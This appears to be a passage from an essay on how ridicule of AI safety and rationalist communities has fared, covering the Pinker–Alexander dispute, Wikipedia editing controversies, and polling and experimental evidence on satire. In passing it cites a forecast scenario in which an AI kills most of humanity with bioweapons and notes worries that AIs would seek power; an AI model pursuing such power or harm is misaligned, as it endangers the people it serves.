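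Critics sometimes mock without citing sources. The blurb for the 16 November 2026 episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast, as reproduced in a directory listing, accuses leading Democrats of getting closer to the technology industry and to "'AI safety' grifters". A grifter is a swindler, so the word makes a claim about motives. Alexander (2026) had answered a version of that claim a month earlier in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He also says that the heads of the AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it doesn't rule out that some companies have found the fear useful. The blurb is too short to make clear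 whether its writers were alleging insincerity or only that companies benefit from the fear.

### The prophets and the puppet show

The dispute over whether ridicule can test an opinion is about three hundred years old, and it also began with people who expected a catastrophe. In 1706 Protestant refugees from southern France, known as the French Prophets, fell into convulsions before crowds in London and announced God's judgment on the city. Some Londoners wanted the courts to punish them. The philosopher Lord Shaftesbury replied in *A Letter Concerning Enthusiasm* (1708) that persecution would only inflame them, and that a puppet show at Bartholomew Fair was already making fun of them. He thought laughter could not harm a true opinion, so people who forbade laughing at theirs deserved suspicion. In *Sensus Communis* (1709) he added, citing an ancient sage, that a joke that can't survive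 serious examination is false wit.

John Brown, an English clergyman, attacked the view that ridicule can test whether an opinion is true in his *Essays on the Characteristics* (1751). He argued that ridicule works by arousing contempt, and that we feel contempt only for what we already believe to be false or base. We therefore have to examine an opinion by reason before we can say whether it deserves ridicule. Athenian audiences laughed at Socrates in Aristophanes' comedy *The Clouds*, but to judge whether he was talking nonsense, we still have to read what he is reported to have said.

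Brown is right that ridicule doesn't show whether a claim is true, and Shaftesbury had partly conceded this by requiring that jokes be examined too. Shaftesbury is more convincing about how to treat people, since a puppet show is kinder than the pillory, where three of the prophets stood in 1707. The prophets also announced that a dead follower named Thomas Emes would rise from his grave on 25 May 1708. He did not, and that failure probably hurt them more than the puppet show or the pillory.

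### One question for two forums

Someone once asked LessWrong's readers for the one thing they would tell SneerClub's users to bridge the "worldview gap", and posted the same question on SneerClub about LessWrong's readers. The organiser banned jargon, allowed condescension, and asked for answers earnest enough to make people cringe.

A SneerClub moderator removed the question there, but the discussion on LessWrong continued, and it didn't go well. In one of the longer answers, a reader explained that "conflict theory" fitted SneerClub better than "mistake theory", talked about bridging the "inferential gap" and defended "Bayesianism", despite a rule of "No jargon". Another reader compared asking SneerClub's users for their reasons to asking chimpanzees why they throw dung. The organiser remarked that this was not the best way to show how LessWrong differed from SneerClub. A SneerClub moderator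 then told the LessWrong readers that they were delusional if they took Yudkowsky's remark about bullies in the SneerClub sidebar at face value, since SneerClub was quoting it sarcastically. A few people did answer the question as intended. One thought that some SneerClub readers had merely picked up a twisted story from the others and were worth talking to earnestly and directly.

The organiser eventually retracted the question, presumably because half of the experiment no longer existed. The experiment is weak evidence because the answers came from a handful of volunteers who happened to see the post, nobody measured whether anyone's opinion changed, and people invited to condescend are likely to do so. The jargon in one answer is slightly stronger evidence, because the writer evidently didn't recognise it as jargon even when writing for hostile strangers under a rule against it.

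### Alexander asks for a duel

On 20 September 2026, twelve days after Coxon resigned, Alexander wrote on X that Steven Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and author of bestsellers in praise of reason and progress, has doubted for years that AI will wipe out humanity. In a second post, Alexander said Pinker's main contributions had been to say, "or to boost other people saying", that people feared AI only because they were male, that their unconventional lifestyles made them untrustworthy, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room.

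In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined to debate. He compared the challenge to a duel and said he would "delope", or fire his pistol into the ground. He objected that formal debates reward zingers and reduce complicated questions to a choice between two sides. He said he found Alexander's integrity inspiring, apologised for any unintended offence, and denied ever calling him names. He still thinks most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the machine that turns our bodies into paper clips, but he wrote that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person."

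By that distinction, Pinker's use of "preposterous" was fair. The word is rude about the scenario, and Alexander can answer it by explaining how the scenario might happen. People who have spent their careers trying to prevent a catastrophe will feel insulted when a famous psychologist calls it absurd, but if that put the word off limits, nobody could call anything absurd. The remarks about men and lifestyles are different, because even if all of them were accurate, they would not change the size of the danger. Pinker's denial that he called Alexander names covers only what he wrote himself, but Alexander had also complained about what Pinker passed on.

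Some of Pinker's earlier remarks are harder to classify because they mix ridicule with argument. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him saying that people who worry about AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities, which "jumped the shark" when they moved from preventing malaria to filling the galaxy with uploaded minds. The jab about membership adds nothing to his argument. The bad habit is piling one dubious assumption on another, and he was arguing that in a long series of uncertain steps, at least one is probably wrong. This is a serious objection that a defender can answer by examining the steps.

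In 2022 Pinker had also ridiculed the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". A reader who quotes the line in the comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* greatly admires Pinker's books but was sad to see him miss the argument. People in AI safety mostly worry that power would be useful to a machine with almost any goal, just as money is useful to a charity that isn't greedy. Pinker's joke answers a different fear, that machines would have a human male's drive to dominate.

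Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, and said he had proposed one only because California law prevented him from proposing a duel. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and promised to deal with the arguments first and Pinker's honour afterwards. He wrote that he would really enjoy standing on a stage and reading Pinker's words aloud, asking "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence.

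This is SneerClub's method, a long quotation with a short comment, and Alexander then uses a milder form of it. He recalls that in 2022 he, Pinker and others argued about GPT-3, an early language model that couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if there are two and someone adds another. Alexander thought bigger models would get it right and Pinker guessed they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker observed that chatbots couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". Alexander puts a steeply rising graph underneath. The joke is fair because Pinker had made predictions that turned out wrong, and readers can see that without already disliking him.

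The letter also contains an argument that doesn't depend on embarrassing anyone. Pinker had said that intelligence isn't a quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines, since any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever exactly the word means, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just below the human level. He added that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, that researchers have found the same pattern in rats and other animals, and that the AI models best at translating are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

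Pinker's second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (23 November 2026), ridicules Alexander as Alexander had wanted to ridicule him. Its first part is headed "Really? Really?" Pinker quotes the passage from *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped to write, in which an AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors, and follows it with a line from Tom Lehrer's comic song about nuclear war. He reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, which makes it likelier than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. He adds that *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year, "about six weeks from now", though its median estimates were somewhat later.

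The quotation is accurate, and the Rubio comparison is a fair way to make a percentage vivid. The six weeks are misleading, because a hurried reader would think Alexander expected the apocalypse by New Year's Day or soon after. In the passage Pinker had just quoted, the killing happens in mid-2030, and the authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to become as capable as people. A joke about the 2030 date would have been nearly as good.

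Later in the essay Pinker calls Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026) thinks deserves a point in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. It is a better joke than the one about six weeks because it puts Gold's objection to such numbers into four words. Pinker also calls concern for the suffering of machines "depraved". It is hard to see how this doesn't reflect badly on the people who feel that concern, though he could say he was attacking only the concern itself.

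Robbins scores the contest in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, including her habit of telling people to check their premises, and gives Pinker the win, two and a half points to one. Robbins's Rand complains that both men think AI is dangerous and needs regulating, and that the public will see only "a frightened man and a calm man". The calm man here is the one who thinks we'll survive, whereas Wennerberg had found Hubinger and Shlegeris too calm to believe.

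### Saints and monsters

Rationalists parody themselves, often more precisely than outsiders do. Astral Codex Ten's *Lives Of The Rationalist Saints* imitates the legends of Christian martyrs. St Felix puts the probability that Covid had a natural origin at 79 per cent, and the Emperor threatens to execute him unless he updates to 100. The Emperor lowers his demand to 90, then begs him to round up to 80. Felix refuses and is crucified, citing research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock showing that the last digit of a forecast contains useful information.

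An outsider would probably have mocked only how silly "79 per cent" sounds. The insider's joke depends on knowing there is a reason for the 9, and it makes fun of Felix for taking a good principle too far. St Clare, who hates believing false things in her dreams, gives up sleep and dies after three weeks. St Michael's captors plan to kill him by whatever method he fails to predict, so he gives them probabilities for every common method and keeps some in reserve for surprises. Members can laugh at all three and still go on calculating probabilities. The post even accepts the old accusation that rationalism is a religion, with popes named Eliezer and Raymond, and exaggerates it so much that it no longer offends them.

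One of the saints, Avi, makes a point about language that outsiders such as Bender and Hanna could have made. When the demon Moloch tempts him to found an "AI lab", Avi replies that he doesn't even like the term, because it suggests disinterested research: "You can just say 'AI company'."

The X account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes makes jokes for people who would never read about St Felix. Its name comes from Yudkowsky's half-joking term for preventing AI from killing everyone, which he used because "AI safety" had come to include lesser problems, such as chatbots that produce offensive text. "Notkilleveryoneism" is a ridiculous word, but a stranger can work out what it means, which isn't true of "alignment". The account mostly mocks AI companies and people who shrug off the danger, and seldom makes people who worry about AI look foolish, so it is closer to campaigning than to self-parody.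 It has often used the shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a smiley-face mask that stands for a chatbot's polite manner.

Neither kind of joke seems to have stopped the mockery. Members were calling their own community a "phyg" by 2012, and in 2025 a reviewer still compared Yudkowsky and Soares's book to a Scientology manual. A joke among friends can't do much about how a phrase sounds to strangers, who don't hear the joke and would need half of it explained. If somebody posted St Felix's last stand on SneerClub without the title, many readers would take it for a sincere example of what it mocks.

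## Has the mockery changed what the public thinks of AI safety?

The mockery has probably not changed what the public thinks of AI safety by much, although nobody has measured its effect directly. Few people visit the sites that specialise in it. Journalists and Wikipedia editors have repeated some of it, mostly the parts about Roko's basilisk and far-right politics. Psychologists have found that ridicule can change beliefs and behaviour, but their experiments weren't about AI.

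### How many people see the jokes?

LessWrong seems to get more traffic than RationalWiki, the best-known website that makes fun of it. Estimates in Similarweb's *Top 10 rationalwiki.org Competitors* (2026) put LessWrong at about 38,000th among the world's websites in January 2026 and RationalWiki at about 149,000th. These ranks are for whole sites. RationalWiki has more than 8,000 articles, many of them about pseudoscience and religious fundamentalism, so most of its visitors probably never read the few about rationalists.

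SneerClub is smaller still, with about 1,250 readers on awful.systems. That site is part of a network of several hundred linked forums that run on the same software. Three trackers put the whole network at between 36,000 and 50,000 active users a month, so even if all of them read SneerClub, it would have at most about 50,000 readers there. These figures exclude SneerClub's readers on Reddit and people who see its jokes in screenshots.

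Jokes on X can reach more people, but far fewer than the warnings they make fun of. Coxon's resignation post had roughly two thousand times as many views after a week as Stuti's joke about AI civilisations had after about a month.

Newspapers and technology sites have probably shown jokes about AI safety to more people than SneerClub has. Their readers tend to see the joke and the warning together. People who laughed at the headline about the New York Jets also learned that a senior researcher at Anthropic thinks AI could kill everybody, and some of them presumably hadn't heard that warning before.

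Most people have never heard of the communities involved. In 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, surveyed about 6,000 American adults and estimated that 6.7 per cent had heard of the movement, or 2.6 per cent by a stricter standard. The figure may well be higher now, because the survey came before the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a prominent effective altruist. Rationalists are probably less well known.

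A simple sum shows why such a small audience matters:

change in the national average = share of people who meet the mockery × average change among them

Suppose 7 per cent of Americans come across mockery of rationalists, and the share of that group who worry about AI falls by 10 percentage points, which would be a large effect. The national figure would fall by 0.7 of a point, too little to detect in a poll of 1,000 people, which has a margin of error of about 3 points.

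The sum counts everyone equally, but some readers have more influence than others. A student who decides against a career in AI safety barely affects a poll but may matter to the field. A journalist who learns about rationalists from their critics can pass the critics' version on to a million people.

### Did one editor shape Wikipedia and the press?

In 2024 the blogger TracingWoodgrains published a long essay arguing that something like this had happened. The essay is about David Gerard, who once tidied up LessWrong's glossary and later mocked the site on RationalWiki and SneerClub. Gerard has also been a Wikipedia administrator since 2004. TracingWoodgrains accuses him of using his knowledge of Wikipedia's rules to make its article on LessWrong dwell on the basilisk and on neoreaction, the anti-democratic movement associated with Mencius Moldbug.

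According to TracingWoodgrains, the claim about neoreaction went round in a circle:

1. From 2014 Gerard wrote on RationalWiki about connections between LessWrong and neoreactionaries.
2. He helped his friend Elizabeth Sandifer with *Neoreaction a Basilisk*. She thanked him for pointing her to sources, and he said he had spent six months "researching, editing, copyediting and helping with the publicity".
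3. Adam Riggio, a friend of Sandifer's, wrote an essay about the book.
4. Gerard cited Riggio's essay on Wikipedia as evidence of the connection.

Wikipedia forbids editors to use their own research and requires a "reliable source" for disputed claims. If TracingWoodgrains is right about the circular sourcing, Gerard followed the sourcing rule in a way that undermined the ban on original research.

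Some of the other sources had no connection to Gerard's friends. The technology site TechCrunch had reported that neoreactionaries sometimes turned up on LessWrong, which TracingWoodgrains accepts. The right-wing site Breitbart and the German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung later described a closer link between the two. TracingWoodgrains suspects that both got this from pages Gerard had worked on, but can't prove it. The German paper's editors replied that the notes for their article no longer existed.

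Gerard declined to answer the essay's accusations before it appeared. "I can't see this as any sort of productive use of my time," he wrote, adding that TracingWoodgrains could surely put something together from the public record. He had already defended himself on Wikipedia. When an editor questioned the section on neoreaction in 2019, he asked what the reliable sources said. When others accused him of a conflict of interest over Scott Alexander, he denied it and asked for evidence from his edits. He also argued that a critic of a fringe movement isn't equivalent to someone who promotes it. This is reasonable in general, since a doctor who edits an article on homeopathy isn't as biased as a homeopath. But it doesn't cover personal quarrels, and in 2021 Wikipedia's editors voted to ban him from editing about Alexander.

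TracingWoodgrains admits to not being neutral, after reading Alexander for years and making friends among the rationalists. Several friendly readers had reservations about the essay. One LessWrong user was uncomfortable with its guesses about Gerard's state of mind. Another praised the careful record of his edits but said the explanations of his motives were unsupported. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter thought the essay understated the connection with neoreaction, and mentioned a party that Curtis Yarvin, who wrote as Moldbug, had held around a recent conference called Manifest.

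The evidence about Wikipedia is fairly good, because anyone can look up who changed an article and when. Some of it favours Gerard. By TracingWoodgrains's own account, Gerard added a survey in which fewer than 2 per cent of LessWrong's users called themselves neoreactionaries, though he later removed it. In late November 2026, Wikipedia's article included a similar figure, 28 people out of 3,060, and a statement that Yudkowsky strongly rejected the movement. Its introduction still mentioned the basilisk and neoreaction.

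The evidence about the press is weaker, and some of it suggests that Wikipedia followed the press rather than the reverse. Slate published its article on the basilisk in July 2014. According to TracingWoodgrains, an administrator other than Gerard added a section on the basilisk to Wikipedia the next day, and Gerard began editing the Wikipedia article the day after that. RationalWiki had covered the basilisk for years by then and may have influenced Slate directly, but that wouldn't have required anyone to manipulate Wikipedia.

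Journalists were also making their own jokes before Gerard started work on the article. In 2012 Nitasha Tiku wrote in the New York Observer that LessWrong's favourite kind of futurism belonged in a 3D cinema rather than a graduate seminar. She added that the site's members were harder to dismiss as a "doomsday cult" because they called themselves "rationalists".

The clearest evidence linking a mocker to a major newspaper is Gerard's own account. After the New York Times published its article on Alexander in February 2021, Gerard wrote that he had sent the reporter, Cade Metz, "SO MUCH material" and could "see the ghosts" of it in the text. He said that every phrase had several sources and that the article was milder than he had hoped. Gerard was in a position to recognise his own material, though he may have overestimated how much difference it made.

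None of this has much to do with rationalist prose. The basilisk became famous partly because of its name, but the arguments over neoreaction and over publishing Alexander's real name would have been the same if he and Yudkowsky had written plainly. Wikipedia's article describes LessWrong's interest in Bayesian inference without joking about it.

A few LessWrong users have described how Wikipedia's article on the site affected them. One, Ben, found LessWrong through Google, liked a couple of posts and checked Wikipedia before reading any more. He thought the article was mostly right but "fixates a weird amount on the basilisk thing". A friend of his later said that everyone on LessWrong was an idiot because of the basilisk, and Ben suspected the friend had read only Wikipedia. Another user said he was only there because the article hadn't put him off. People it did put off wouldn't have been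 on LessWrong to say so, which makes the damage hard to estimate from users' accounts.

### A political writer meets the rationalists

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 led political journalists such as Josh Marshall, the founder of the American politics site Talking Points Memo, to look into a community they had never needed to understand. Marshall wrote that he found the AI safety debate hard to make sense of and lacked the background to give definite answers. He had been vaguely aware of rationalism and effective altruism, but they hadn't seemed relevant to much that he cared about. Then he read in the Wall Street Journal that Coxon had spent his formative years in London's rationalist circles.

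In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, Marshall first makes fun of the name, wondering how these "dorks" got exclusive rights to the word "rationalism" and calling it a "rough day for Descartes". The joke is fair, because rationalists in philosophy are people like René Descartes who think that reason alone can give us knowledge of the world. Their traditional opponents, the empiricists, rely on observation. LessWrong's users talk constantly about evidence, so on this question they would mostly side with the empiricists.

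Marshall didn't need RationalWiki to think of this. Tiku had joked about the same word fourteen years earlier, and the *Parks and Recreation* writers didn't need LessWrong to invent their Reasonabilists. When strangers keep making the same joke, the most likely explanation is that people find the name funny, so a researcher counting such jokes couldn't assume that one writer had influenced another.

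He then says he will argue that the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously) are "a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas". He abbreviates the three to "ERL". He says that finding so many "AI doomers" in this world gives him "a lot of pause", but adds that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine."

This is good reasoning by the odds rule. If Marshall thinks rationalists would predict disaster whether or not AI was dangerous, their predictions are equally likely in both cases, so he should ignore them and stay as uncertain as he was before. To conclude from their predictions that AI is safe, he would have to think rationalists were more likely to raise the alarm when there was no danger, and even their harshest critics seldom say that.

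A reader can come to despise the rationalists and stay just as worried about AI. Most polls cover only AI, so they can't measure this damage to the rationalists' reputation.

### What experiments on ridicule have found

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether the label "doomer" or satire about AI risk changes what people think of the danger or of those who warn about it. Researchers have tested the effects of ridicule and satire about other topics.

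Gábor Orosz and colleagues published the most encouraging result for mockers in *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (2016). In an online experiment, they randomly assigned 813 Hungarians to different messages. Some got rational arguments against conspiracy theories, some got ridicule of the people who believe them, and some got an appeal to empathize with the people the theories blame. The arguments and the ridicule reduced belief in the theories, while the appeal to empathy made no difference. The messages worked better on people who thought the speaker was intelligent and competent.

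Ridicule can evidently change minds, at least briefly. The finding about competence suggests that Steven Pinker would have more success with a joke about AI risk than an anonymous regular on SneerClub. But the experiment only tested ridicule of conspiracy theories, so it doesn't show whether ridicule works as well against something true, which is what Yudkowsky and Aaronson object to. The Hungarian participants may also have known that most educated people reject conspiracy theories, and there is no such agreement about AI.

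*Jeer Pressure* (2000), by Leslie Janes and James Olson, reports two experiments on how ridicule affects people who watch it. University students watched videotapes of comedy. Some saw a person ridicule somebody else, others saw a person ridicule himself, and the rest saw humour that didn't ridicule anyone. Those who saw somebody else ridiculed were then more likely to conform to other people's opinions, and more afraid of failing, than the other students.

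If the same thing happens with AI, mockery may affect what people say more than what they believe. A civil servant who has seen Gizmodo call Coxon an "AI Doomlord" might keep worrying about AI but not mention it in a meeting. An anonymous poll would miss that silence too. Janes and Olson didn't test opinions about public controversies, though, and conformity can work in either direction. At a company where most of the staff fear a catastrophe, someone who wants to fit in will keep quiet about their doubts.

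Satire can also inform people. In *A Statistically Representative Climate Change Debate* (2017), Paul Brewer and Jessica McKnight tested the effects of a television sketch by the comedian John Oliver. Oliver complains that news programmes give one sceptic and one scientist equal time, then stages a fairer debate between three sceptics and ninety-seven people representing the scientific consensus. Viewers of the sketch became more likely to believe in global warming and to think that most scientists believe in it. The effect on beliefs about scientists was stronger among people who weren't very interested in science or the environment.

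Oliver's joke works because the crowd itself shows how far the experts agree. A satirist would find it hard to do the same for AI extinction, since researchers' estimates in the 2023 survey ranged from almost zero to 70 per cent or more. A representative crowd might not help the mockers either. Between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so Hubinger could look quite ordinary among them.

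None of these studies tested mockery of style. The study in Hungary didn't use parodies of epistemic statuses, and Oliver wasn't making fun of how climate scientists talk. A direct test would be cheap. Researchers could show one group of strangers Hubinger's post by itself, a second the post with the Jets joke, a third the post with Gold's objection to the number, and a fourth a version in plainer words. They could then ask everyone how likely a catastrophe is and, separately, how much they trust Hubinger. If the joke lowered only trust in Hubinger, that would suggest many people react as Marshall did.

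### Did people become less worried?

Americans have become more worried about AI in general since 2021, but about as many of them feared extinction in 2025 as in 2023. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 and found that 50 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In 2021, 37 per cent were more concerned than excited.

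In a poll by the company YouGov in April 2023, 46 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. In mid-2025 the figure was 43 per cent, a difference small enough to ignore. "Somewhat concerned" is also a mild answer, and people who give it may not have thought about the subject before they were asked.

Support for strict limits was also high. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64 per cent wanted nobody to build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. Campaigners may word such questions to favour their cause, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but this much support would be odd if a decade of jokes had made the subject ridiculous.

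In the same years, "doomer" and "p(doom)" spread from a few forums to national newspapers. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, famous scientists began to issue warnings, and people started to see AI at work and in their children's homework. Any of these could have raised concern by more than the jokes reduced it, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the mockery failed or backfired. There is no way to know whether the 50 per cent would have been 52 or 60 without the jokes.

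Public concern about AI may also lead to mockery. SneerClub's regulars were joking about Yudkowsky when hardly anyone had heard of him, but Gizmodo and Tom's Hardware had no reason to joke about extinction until many people were talking about it. Mockery of that kind is partly a result of public concern, so the two would rise together even if no joke or headline changed anyone's mind.

All of these polls also predate September 2026, when Coxon's post reached far more people than any earlier warning from inside an AI company. They measure what Americans thought before most of them had heard an Anthropic employee estimate the risk of extinction, and before people joked about that estimate.

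### Distrust of the companies

Many people who dismiss AI safety think that AI companies benefit from frightening everyone, and don't mention how safety researchers write. For example, Kat Tenbarge, a journalist who covers internet culture, calls apocalyptic announcements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (2026). She says that while people worry about extinction, they are already suffering from AI's pollution, disinformation and fake nude pictures.

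Tenbarge mocks Coxon too, for having worked at Anthropic for "about six weeks" or at most a few months, and for predicting that AI will kill us "via, of course, unspecified means". The second joke is slightly unfair, since he had mentioned hacked infrastructure and biological weapons. Neither joke is about jargon. Coxon wrote in ordinary English that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and Tenbarge understood him but didn't believe him.

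Accusations about motives are a problem for anyone who blames the public's distrust on rationalist language, because different wording cannot answer them. Coxon's best reply to such an accusation was that he had given up shares by leaving.

Alexander's evidence that the fear is sincere counts against the idea that companies spread it for profit. But the idea can affect opinion even if it is false, as long as people find it plausible. It is easier to believe when a company warns of extinction while preparing to sell shares.

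Researchers have tested Tenbarge's other argument, that talk of extinction takes attention away from harm that is already happening. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw different news headlines about AI, some of which warned of catastrophe. Those headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they had read, people worried more about immediate problems than about catastrophic ones.

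The experiments therefore count against Tenbarge's distraction theory, at least over the few minutes a study lasts, but they support her sense of what people care about. Pew found something similar when it asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, given by 27 per cent, was that AI would weaken people's skills and their connections with one another. People with that worry may find talk of extinction remote even if they have never seen it mocked.

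Distrust of companies and more immediate worries explain most of the public's scepticism better than mockery does, partly because far more people have encountered an AI company than have encountered SneerClub. These causes can also reinforce one another. Readers who already suspect a sales pitch will probably find a phrase like "solve alignment for superintelligence" more suspicious than other readers will, and a joke about it may confirm their suspicion.

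Not all of Tenbarge's followers shared her confidence. After she reposted a sceptical thread about Coxon, she received many messages, some from people who couldn't see why an industry would want to advertise that it might wipe out humanity, and others from people who were frightened.
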